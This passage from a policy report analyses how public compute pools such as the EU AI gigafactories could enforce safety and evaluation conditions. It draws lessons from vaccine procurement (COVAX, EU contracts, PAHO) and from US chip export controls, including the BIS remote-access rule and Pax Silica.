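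These cases have been slow. Rantos's opinion came almost five and a half years after the first request for the contracts, which is longer than the five years for which the EU will pay for its first gigafactory hours. If a pool keeps its safety terms secret, outsiders may learn what they were only after the contract has expired. They would also be unable to tell that the administrator had granted an exemption. A pool could keep prices confidential and still publish the safety terms, inspection results and any penalties, none of which contain much that a competitor could use. The pool would have to agree this with operators before signing, because a confidentiality clause may prevent publication afterwards.

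### What a buyer of computing time could do

Unlike a vaccine buyer, a buyer of access time can pay after delivery and stop at any point, but it may hesitate to use these advantages.

Suppose the operator of a large gigafactory receives €400 million of public money over five years, or €20 million a quarter, for a third of its capacity. The contract requires the operator to keep stored models on a separate, guarded network, which costs it €5 million a year. To save money, the operator quietly dismisses the guards.

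The mildest remedy is to **withhold part of the payment**. The pool loses nothing by doing this, because it keeps its computing hours. A 10% deduction would cost the operator €2 million a quarter, more than the €1.25 million it saves by breaching the condition. But if inspectors have only a one-in-four chance of detecting the breach in any quarter, the expected deduction is €0.5 million and the breach is profitable. The pool would then need to deduct at least €5 million, a quarter of the payment, or treat a breach as having lasted since the last clean inspection. With yearly inspections, the second rule could bring the deduction to €8 million for a year in which the operator saved €5 million.

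The pool could also stop using the machines, and stop paying for them, until the operator complied. This would hurt the pool more, because it would lose roughly 30 million chip-hours a quarter at the site's opening size. Start-ups would have to pause their training runs, and public services that depend on the machines would need to find computing power elsewhere.

Termination can be a weaker penalty than the 10% deduction, depending on what the operator could get for the same hours elsewhere. If a cloud company would pay €370 million for them, as in the earlier example, the operator would lose €1.5 million a quarter, which is less than the deduction. If the market had collapsed and the hours would fetch only €200 million, termination would cost the operator €10 million a quarter. So the threat is weakest when computing power is scarce, which is also when the pool would find it hardest to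 replace the capacity. After a new tender, a new consortium may need up to 18 months to open a site.

Excluding the operator from future contracts harms the pool less, provided that the pool has other suppliers. The EU could stop buying from AstraZeneca because Pfizer could make up the shortfall. A pool with seven operators can exclude one more easily than a pool that depends on a single operator, but only if the other six have spare computing hours. The pool could pay for a small reserve at several sites, or write into each contract a right to move its users to another operator at the first operator's expense. Threatening to withhold the second phase of funding for the European gigafactories could have a similar effect.

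### Would a buyer that needs the capacity punish the seller?

The Commission's record suggests that it often would not. Two manufacturers had delivered only a third of their doses. The Commission sued one of them, and gave up its compensation in exchange for a delivery schedule. That was reasonable for a buyer that wanted vaccine, but other manufacturers would have learned that the penalty for late delivery was small.

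Safety conditions are likely to fare worse. Late doses harmed the buyers' own citizens, and ministers heard about it every day. When an operator neglects security, the pool still receives all the computing time it paid for, and the people at risk are mostly strangers, such as the customers of a bank that someone might later attack with a stolen model. Officials would be blamed for interrupted projects if they suspended the operator, but they would probably hear no complaints about doing nothing unless a theft became public.

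A pool can reduce this temptation by deciding on penalties before it needs the capacity. The contract could set deductions that apply automatically whenever an independent inspector reports a breach, so that the administrator would have to act publicly to cancel one. The amounts should be modest, both so that the pool will actually use them and because courts in Belgium and many other countries can reduce penalties they find clearly excessive.

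Letting someone other than the administrator enforce the terms would also help. The Commission and AstraZeneca could settle their dispute because nobody else had a say in it. The members of Parliament who wanted to read the contracts had a legal right of their own, and they were still pursuing it five years later. A compute contract could give each member government, or the laboratory that tests the models, the right to demand a deduction that the administrator has failed to make. Governments might then use safety complaints to settle other disputes with an operator, so an arbitrator would have to screen the complaints.

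The vaccine contracts' liability terms suggest another approach. An operator may worry that victims will sue it if a customer uses its chips to build something harmful. The pool could offer to cover such claims for public hours if the operator had screened the customer and met its security duties. An operator that failed to do so would lose that protection without anyone having to impose a fine, much as a vaccine manufacturer lost it through gross negligence. A serious incident could prove very expensive for the pool, and the offer would give little incentive to an operator that thought a lawsuit unlikely.

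Penalties against members need a different design. Pfizer has a judgment against two governments and has spent months arguing over air-traffic fees in its effort to collect. A pool that had to collect fines from a member this way would probably give up. It could enforce penalties more easily if it already held something the member wanted, as PAHO does when it reduces a late payer's credit. A compute pool could take a deposit from each member when it joins, or cut the next year's computing hours for a government that resold its share to a banned user. Neither penalty requires a court, though a government that no longer wanted the hours would lose only its deposit.

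## Holding the pool together: COVAX and members who buy elsewhere

A government that would lose only a deposit by leaving a pool has little reason to accept conditions it dislikes. The fifth premise of the argument for safety conditions is that members and users cannot easily go elsewhere. COVAX, the worldwide pool for COVID-19 vaccines, severely tested this premise. Nearly every government joined, but the richest members bought almost all their vaccine outside it.

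### Two ways to join and an easy way out

In the Gavi-commissioned *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) count 193 participants, including the 92 poorer economies that donors supported. KFF's *COVAX and the United States* lists 98 governments and economies that by January 2021 had committed to pay their own way. Gavi, which administered the pool, wanted these self-financing members for their money and the size of their orders. In return it offered them insurance, since a government that had ordered one vaccine directly could get a different one from the pool if the first failed in trials.

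Each self-financing member chose what share of its population to cover, between 10% and 50%, and then picked one of two arrangements. Gavi's *COVAX Facility Explainer* illustrates both with a country of 70 million people that wants to cover 30% of its population, which takes 42 million doses at two per person.

| | Committed purchase | Optional purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Payment up front | $1.60 a dose, $67.2 million in all | $3.10 a dose, $130.2 million in all |
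| Financial guarantee | $8.95 a dose, $375.9 million in all | $0.40 a dose, $16.8 million in all |
| Right to refuse a vaccine | Only if it costs more than $21.10 a dose | Yes, vaccine by vaccine |

The richest members made an easy exit a condition of joining COVAX. A committed buyer put $443.1 million behind its order, while an optional buyer risked at most $147 million, a third as much. If an optional buyer refused a vaccine, it lost the part of its payment that Gavi had already invested in that vaccine. Gulf News reported at the time that members could also sign their own contracts with manufacturers. According to Cooper and colleagues, the British government pressed for the optional arrangement, and some donors linked their gifts to it.

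WHO set the rule for sharing out doses. Each participant would receive vaccine in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people, and none would receive more until all had been offered that much. Until about September 2021, the rule ignored doses that countries had obtained elsewhere, so a country that had vaccinated most of its adults through its own contracts had the same priority as one that had vaccinated nobody.

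Gavi aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, 950 million of them to the poorer participants. By then just under 1 billion had reached 144 countries, including 833 million for the poorer participants, most of which arrived in the last months of the year. COVAX came close to 2 billion only by the time it closed in December 2023.

### Rich members bought first

By August 2020 Gavi had one binding purchase contract, with the Serum Institute of India. By then the American government had paid at least six developers for a claim on 800 million doses if their vaccines succeeded. By March 2021 it had secured at least 1.2 billion doses, more than three for every resident. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the designers of COVAX expected rich countries to buy for themselves but did not foresee how fast or how much they would buy.

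COVAX's lower prices made it harder to compete for doses. It paid an estimated $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average, so a manufacturer could earn about three times as much by selling a dose to a rich country. Several people told the evaluators that manufacturers had supplied other customers before COVAX, but no manufacturer has admitted this and the evidence is inconclusive. Either way, Gavi had little recourse against late suppliers because most of its contracts lacked enforceable delivery dates.

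The rich countries could do all of this while remaining in COVAX. In 2021 the pool supplied 1.3% of the vaccine delivered to its high-income self-financing members. Brazil, an upper-middle-income member, got 3% of its doses from COVAX, bought 42% directly and made the remaining 55% at home under licence. Brazilian officials valued the pool as insurance. The effect was also self-reinforcing, because slow deliveries led other countries to look elsewhere for vaccine, and their departure further reduced the pool's bargaining power.

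### Money and a single large supplier

Gavi's rules required it to have cash to cover every binding purchase. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion for the poorer participants' vaccine but had handed over only $400 million, mostly because governments need time to get spending approved. Gavi's finance committee did not at first let Gavi cover the gap with its own funds. By the end of that year Gavi had two binding contracts, totaling 370 million doses.

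Accounts differ on how much COVAX's early shortage of cash mattered. Some interviewees said it held up contracts, while some senior insiders said it never delayed a finished deal. The large agreements with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson came months after the money had arrived, which supports the second group. Rich countries' head start probably did more harm than the late money, though a buyer with cash in mid-2020 might have had a better place in the queue.

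Gavi's largest early commitment was to the Serum Institute, the world's biggest vaccine manufacturer. Gavi paid it $300 million in advance, half the price of 200 million doses at $3 each, and the company was to use the money to expand production. Gavi expected the institute to supply 64% of COVAX's doses in the first five months of 2021. Then a deadly second wave hit India, and in April the government halted vaccine exports. Most of the doses the Serum Institute made that year stayed in India, including those from capacity that COVAX's money had helped to build.

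RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), a second evaluation for Gavi and its partners, gives this dependence as the main reason for the early shortage. Cooper and colleagues put more weight on competition from rich countries. The two explanations are compatible, because rich countries had already booked much of what the other leading manufacturers could make, leaving Gavi few alternatives to the Serum Institute, which it had bought from for years. Cooper and colleagues call Gavi's reliance on the Institute reasonable at the time.

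### Donated doses, refugees and absent recipients

Gavi had left donations out of COVAX's original design because in the 2009 influenza pandemic countries had relied on rich governments' leftover doses, which arrived late. After India halted exports, Gavi needed donations, and by the end of 2021 they made up about half of the doses COVAX had shipped. Each donation required an agreement between Gavi, the manufacturer and the donor. Some donors specified which countries should receive their doses, and some sent vaccine that was about to expire, which recipients refused or had to throw away. Health ministries were supposed to get three months' notice of a delivery and often got much less. Gavi staff who worked with countries reported pressure to get them to accept donations even where few people wanted the doses.

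COVAX also largely failed to reach refugees and other people whom national vaccination programmes missed. In March 2021 it set aside 5% of its donor-funded supply for them, known as the "humanitarian buffer". But manufacturers wanted an indemnity, a promise that somebody else would pay if a patient sued them. Unlike governments, charities vaccinating people in war zones could not give that promise. The buffer achieved little because manufacturers were slow to waive the demand and there was too little money to deliver the doses.

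The poorer countries also had little say in COVAX. A small group of Gavi staff, donors and industry representatives did most of the design work in 2020. Gavi replies that wider consultation would have taken too long in an emergency. It later set up a group that the poorer participants could join, but as many as 400 people joined its calls and the group mostly passed on information. Cooper and colleagues think this weakened recipients' sense that COVAX was theirs, compared with regional schemes such as the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust. Few representatives of the poorer countries responded to them, however, so their evidence also includes little from those countries.

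By 2022 the shortage had become a surplus, and Gavi had to renegotiate with manufacturers because it had more vaccine on order than countries wanted. According to RTI International, among the hardest questions when COVAX closed was what to do with the money that self-financing members had committed.

### Who depended on COVAX

COVAX did far better for the countries with no alternative. It supplied 79% of the vaccine that reached its low-income participants in 2021, and Gavi puts its share of the supply in low-income countries at 74% by the end of the program. Its first international delivery reached Ghana in February 2021, about two months after rich countries began vaccinating, whereas poor countries have usually waited years for a new vaccine. Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?* reports that nearly 90% of COVAX's doses went to lower-income economies. Without the pool, many of them would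 probably have had almost no vaccine for most of 2021.

Even a large share of a small supply can be too little. By November 2023, about 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 33% in low-income countries, according to Watal in *Improving Global Governance of Pandemic Response*. The pool was only partly to blame for the gap, because demand in poorer countries had fallen by the time supply was plentiful.

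The contrast between 79% and 1.3% is the most useful result for the fifth premise. A strict condition on Gavi's doses would have governed most vaccination in the poorest countries and hardly any in the richest. A pool can bind the members that depend on it, and those members have the least power to object.

### Why some pools last

Parmaksiz, Bal and colleagues (2023), in *From promise to practice*, interviewed 11 procurement specialists and reviewed published accounts of pools for medicines and vaccines. They describe four stages in a pool's development. In the promise stage, buyers agree that they share a problem. In the creation stage, they settle on goals, money and an administrator. In the early operational stage, the administrator places its first orders and learns from its mistakes. In the mature stage, buying is routine, and buyers and sellers trust the administrator. A pool can fail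 at any stage if its members' interests diverge.

The Pacific island states' pool for buying medicines never got past the creation stage, because they could not agree on common rules or pay for a secretariat. Guinea, Mali and Niger bought five antimicrobial medicines together in 1998 and saved between 7% and 27%, but stopped because their governments lost interest. The Gulf states' pool, which started in 1978, had reached maturity when Saudi Arabia, with over 70% of the pool's market, began to buy medicines through a national agency. An official told researchers that the pool's yearly purchases had fallen from about $2.8 billion to between $1.5 billion and $1.7 billion.

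A common price can also push members out of a pool. *Aggregating Demand for Pharmaceuticals is Appealing, but Pooling Is Not a Panacea*, a note from the Center for Global Development, explains that a seller with few competitors charges each country as much as it will pay. If the countries pool, the single price is around the average, which is more than the most price-sensitive member would have paid alone. Suppose three countries of equal size would separately pay $4, $8 and $12 a dose. The pool's price is $8, so the first country does better by leaving. The average then rises to $10, which gives the second country a reason to leave too. Even if pooling cuts the price to a fifth below the average, the three countries would pay $6.40 and the first would still leave. The other two would then pay $8, so the second would gain nothing by staying.

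CGD suggests pooling countries that are similarly sensitive to price, or charging members different prices. Safety conditions raise the same difficulty because they cost some members more than others. The member with the highest costs has the strongest reason to leave, and if it is also a large buyer, as Saudi Arabia was, the pool loses much of its bargaining power when it does.

Two pools have tried to limit outside buying with rules. The Gulf states must buy more than 60% of their vaccines through their pool, and the Eastern Caribbean scheme forbids its members to buy listed medicines anywhere else. CGD still lists outside purchases among the Caribbean pool's problems, even though its members have much in common.

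PAHO's fund has lasted since the 1970s without such a ban. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico mostly order only the vaccines they do not make themselves. The fund survives because it gives smaller members low prices, a line of credit, and staff help with forecasting demand and securing a line in the national budget, all of which they would struggle to get alone. Manufacturers get one customer that pays on time. When COVAX began, PAHO invited its members to join as a bloc through the fund they already used.

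These advantages took decades to build and followed a political decision. According to CGD, its senior fellow Prashant Yadav told a 2021 meeting on PAHO's medicines fund that technical benefits are typically not enough to make countries buy together. Lower prices alone may therefore not keep members in a compute pool while it adds conditions.

### When a developer stays

Host governments are one of two kinds of party that might buy outside a compute pool. In the European scheme they have a good reason to stay, since the EU adds up to a euro for each euro they put in. They can still do as COVAX's rich members did and make separate deals, renting other machines for projects they would prefer to keep away from the pool's rules. Some will have to rent elsewhere at first, because the pool's sites will not open for a year or more and the deadline for the smaller ones has already slipped.

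Developers can leave more easily, because anyone with a credit card or a contract can rent chips from a commercial cloud. A developer gains from the pool if the hours it needs, multiplied by the saving per hour, exceed the cost of meeting the conditions. The figures below are invented to show which quantities matter.

Suppose a commercial cloud charges €1 for an H100-equivalent hour. This is more than the roughly €0.67 an hour in the earlier example (€400 million for a third of a large gigafactory over five years), because a small customer would pay more than a government buying in bulk. A start-up needs 10 million hours. To meet the release clause, it spends €0.5 million on staff and paperwork and loses €2 million in business while it waits 30 days for the laboratory, so the conditions cost it €2.5 million. A large company needs 100 million hours, and a month's delay costs it €30 million.

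| User | Saving in the pool | Cost of the conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team, 5,000 free hours | €5,000 | €500 for an identity check | Stays |
| Start-up, 10 million free hours | €10 million | €2.5 million | Stays |
| Start-up, 10 million hours at a 10% discount | €1 million | €2.5 million | Leaves |
| Large company, 100 million hours at a 10% discount | €10 million | €30.5 million | Leaves |

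If its hours are free, the start-up stays, because it is €7.5 million better off than if it left. If it has to pay, it stays only for a discount of more than 25%, and the large company needs more than 30%. A discount alone will therefore not keep commercial customers under a condition of this kind unless it is much larger than operators would normally offer.

Even the start-up with free hours can avoid the clause, which applies only above 7 million hours. If its model needs 9 million, it can take 7 million from the pool and buy the other 2 million for €2 million, which is cheaper than complying. This saves money on any project of between 7 million and 9.5 million hours if moving the work costs nothing. But moving a large training run takes engineers' time, so the range is probably somewhat narrower.

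The start-up that needs 10 million hours is better off complying when it begins, but once it has used 8 million, the remaining free hours are worth only €2 million. It could then finish training on a commercial cloud, release the model untested and end up €0.5 million better off than if it had complied. Providing the hours in instalments of 2 million and withholding the last one would not be enough to stop it.

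Under a repayment clause, a developer that releases an untested model would owe the market price of the free hours it has used, which for the start-up would be €8 million. The administrator would need only the billing records and the release date to prove its claim, much as Pfizer needed only the order and the price. But a start-up may have no money left to repay. If the pool demanded a bank guarantee in advance, as Gavi did from its committed buyers, many small developers could not provide one and would be shut out, as the charities were by the indemnity.

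### Closing the gap

**Common rules for every cloud** would remove the commercial cloud's advantage. If every cloud had to require the same tests, the start-up with a 10% discount would lose its €1 million saving by leaving the pool and gain nothing in return. A pool cannot impose this on operators it does not buy from, so governments would have to legislate. Even under a European law, the start-up could still rent computing power over the internet from Texas or Abu Dhabi. A duty on every model offered in Europe, like those in the AI Act, would apply wherever the start-up rented. That duty would not depend on the pool, though the pool could still supply the laboratory.

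Exclusivity means a developer promises to do all the training for a declared model on the pool's machines. This would stop the start-up from splitting its work at 7 million hours. Governments have accepted such promises. The EU's vaccine scheme, for example, barred its members from negotiating separately with the same manufacturers. But the pool would have trouble detecting a breach, because other clouds do not share their billing records with it. Exclusivity also restricts developers. Those receiving free hours would probably accept it, but a large company that uses several clouds would not. A partial rule like the Gulf's 60% would be useless here, because a developer could do the training it wanted to hide in the other 40%.

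A larger subsidy works, but it quickly becomes expensive. A 25% discount on all the commercial hours of a large gigafactory at its opening size, about 231 million hours a year, would cost governments about €58 million a year, compared with the €80 million a year they pay for their own hours. Limiting the discount to developers that have to be tested would cost much less, but governments would still pay more than €30 million to keep one large company, which could be the kind they least want to subsidise.

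Reducing the cost of meeting the conditions would be cheaper. If the laboratory took 10 days instead of 30 and the pool paid for the start-up's staff and paperwork, the conditions would cost the start-up about €0.7 million, and a 10% discount would be enough to keep it. The large company's costs would fall to about €10 million, the value of its discount, so it might stay or leave. To save time, the laboratory could test a nearly finished copy of the model during training, then use the 10 days to check what had changed. However, the pool would have to pay for more testers, and a short final check might miss an ability that appeared only at the end.

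## Conditions set by the supplier's government

Even if the members of a compute pool agree on every condition, another government may already have decided who can use the machines. Nearly all the chips they could buy are American designs, and the US government controls their export. This bears on the sixth premise of the argument for safety conditions, that a pool is free to set its own terms. India's 2021 halt on vaccine exports showed that a supplier's government can hold back goods a pool has already ordered. American chip controls give the US government the same power and also let it attach lasting conditions.

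### How an American export licence reaches a buyer abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences for advanced chips. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan. The rules still apply after a sale, so an owner may need a licence to send a chip to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country. BIS can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions to it.

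Nvidia would not need a licence merely to sell a consortium in Spain 3,400 Rubin chips, enough to open a medium-sized gigafactory. It would need one if the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, in another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The seller therefore has to find out who owns its customer.

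Even Chinese companies can buy some chips, subject to conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licensing of chips like Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the newest chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include a certificate about supply, third-party tests, checks on customers and safeguards on remote access. The conditions require tests of the chips but not of the AI models that customers train on them.

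### The worldwide rule of 2025

For a few months BIS was on course to impose security conditions on data centres in most of the world. The first step was a voluntary scheme in October 2024. BIS would approve a foreign data centre once, and American companies could then ship chips there without a licence for each order, somewhat as vaccine buyers rely on WHO's approval of a factory. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give detailed information about their customers and security measures. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

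In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licensing to the whole world. Kharon, a trade-risk research firm, describes three tiers of countries: close allies, which could buy with few limits; a large middle tier; and countries under arms embargoes, which could buy almost nothing. Each middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, and more if BIS had approved the data centres. Approved sites were to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

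Small buyers were exempt. BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is about 15,800 for an H100. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the exemption limit as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad on chips made with American technology. At the rate used for the release clause, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which the smallest gigafactory could supply in about four months. The rule could therefore have given the US government a say in where some European developers sent models they had trained in Europe.

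The country tiers would have been the worst part of the American rule for a European pool. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC, according to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on EU affairs. The rule put eight of them, including France and Germany, among the close allies and the other ten, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier, so a joint order for chips under Article 12b would have faced different limits in different countries. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* gives the Commission's objection that the rule restricted exports to "selected EU Member States".

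In May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to apply, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called the requirements burdensome. Nvidia had campaigned against them, and allied governments had complained. But the text stayed in the regulations, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned investors in February that a later administration could start enforcing it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that BIS's announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the 2025 rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, 22 months after issuing it. The EU's first contracts for computing time will run much longer, for five years.

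### What applies now

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly closes a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export. BIS (2026) wants to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its restrictions.

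A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of capacity to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or the other restricted places. That limit is about 760 H100s, or 3% of the smallest gigafactory. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked sites count as one data centre, and a data centre that takes on such customers after delivery can also need a licence. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

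This is a use condition on computing time, and it passes the four tests fairly well. The limit is numerical, BIS can investigate, and no operator can grant itself an exemption. An operator that breaks the rule may lose access to the next generation of chips, which is a serious penalty because chips become outdated so quickly. Its weakness is that the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a customer can hide its real owner behind other companies.

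The November rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though buyers with an American parent can be exempt. If those governments set up a pool, it would need licences that an American cloud company operating there might not need. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

Washington can also restrict finished models. After the June order against Anthropic's models, the Commission asked that such measures not discriminate against partners, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The order lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that a city government using the pool's hours to run a service on an American model could lose that service overnight.

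### The agreements with the EU

In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to work against "technology leakage to destinations of concern" (Bermingham 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, by the American think tank CEPA, notes that the EU promised to align its safeguards with American requirements, while the United States would only "endeavor to facilitate" exports once the safeguards were in place. CEPA expects Washington to approve individual operators and sites, perhaps with inspections, regular reports and a duty to keep the chips at authorised facilities.

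At Leicht's estimate of a little under $100,000 for each installed Blackwell chip, $40 billion would pay for more than 400,000 of them, or about a million H100-equivalents. The seven gigafactories together need only 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion, so private companies would have to buy much of the rest. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave the trade deal its final approval that month. The purchase is still a statement of intent, with no penalty if Europe buys less or if Washington refuses a licence.

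The Commission followed this up in 2026 with letters of intent from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Its announcement, which CDE Almería reproduces, describes their purpose as "seamless access to necessary hardware" for the gigafactory consortia, but gives no quantities, prices, delivery dates or security terms. The letters may help a consortium get a place in the queue for chips, but a chipmaker cannot promise a licence that only BIS can grant. The Commission could also usefully have used the letters to ask for chips that support location checks, which need the manufacturer's cooperation.

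### The Gulf deals

American agreements with the Gulf states involve far more computing power, and their security terms are largely secret. During Trump's visit in 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, mostly for American cloud companies and other large firms. The Tech Capital (2026) reports that OpenAI's part, Stargate UAE, would start with 200 megawatts in 2026 and grow to 1 gigawatt.

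In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. It said both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them. American law keeps most information about export licences confidential. The requirements may well be binding, because BIS can refuse the next shipment, and the November 2026 rule restored older licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But outsiders cannot check whether the security and reporting requirements are binding, and other buyers cannot copy them.

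### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Pax Silica is an American initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure the supply chains behind AI. The closest thing to a security condition in its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is a statement that the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. The declaration mentions trustworthy AI systems once, without defining them, and sets no standard, deadline or penalty, so it fails the four tests.

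The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bean counts 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Tao's article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), cites a Euronews report that the Commission considers the declaration not legally binding and that France has called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

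On 15 November 2026, ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, seeks to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. No EU government signed it. The ten proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that they left open how to carry out the commitments. In a separate, more concrete project, the US State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and identify risky cargo, which could make smuggling chips harder.

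Membership in Pax Silica does not exempt a country from export controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on the same day that BIS announced licence requirements for chip sales to Singapore. The initiative may matter more as a source of informal pressure. Kara (2026), in *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'*, expects Washington to cite the initiative when asking allies to align their export controls.

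Pax Silica could also make evaluation conditions harder to defend politically. Nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration in June that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Opponents of model testing could cite it against a pool's testing conditions, although a buyer's terms for its own purchase are not regulation.

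### Little room, or a floor to build on

On a pessimistic reading, these controls leave a buyers' pool little room to set its own conditions. The US government decides which countries and companies get chips, it changes the rules often, and one delayed licence could delay a gigafactory. A pool that needs BIS's goodwill may hesitate to make demands, especially if they would require American cloud companies to have models tested at European sites. The EU has also already offered to align its safeguards in exchange for a US promise to try to facilitate chip exports.

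On a more hopeful reading, the American rules give the pool a minimum to build on, since they don't stop a buyer from being stricter. To stay within the limit of 12 million TPP, an operator has to know who really owns its large customers and how much capacity they use, which is most of the information needed to apply the release clause. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which supply about 6.7 million GPU-hours in a year, close to the 7 million above which the release clause applies.

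The American rules also reduce the problem of users going elsewhere. The November rule applies to data centres abroad that use advanced American chips, so a customer with a hidden Chinese parent gains little by moving from Spain to Abu Dhabi.

The supplier government's minimum conditions leave a large gap for Europe. The security obligations in the 2025 rule never became a general standard for data centres. The current licence rules for a site in Spain mainly concern who owns the buyer and its customers, and do not require guards at the server room or protection for stored models. Until the EU and the United States agree on detailed safeguards, the pool has to write those conditions itself.

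The hopeful reading seems more accurate for evaluation conditions and limits on the pool's own hours, but the pessimistic one is more accurate about who can join and who can use the machines. In practice, a pool can be stricter than Washington but not more lenient. This limit will rarely affect the European purchase, because EuroHPC's list of eligible countries already leaves out China, but it would affect a pool that included Brazil or Malaysia from its first order of chips.

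The American rules are meant to prevent diversion, in which chips or the use of them reach countries that Washington distrusts. The 2025 rule would have covered model weights as well. None of these measures deals with how a model behaves. A Chinese-owned company in Milan that wanted 1,000 H100-equivalents to schedule hospital appointments could trigger the licence requirement, but a French start-up that wanted the same amount to train a model that breaks into computer networks would not. An evaluation condition in the gigafactory's contract could apply to the start-up, and the pool could add one without a licence from Washington.
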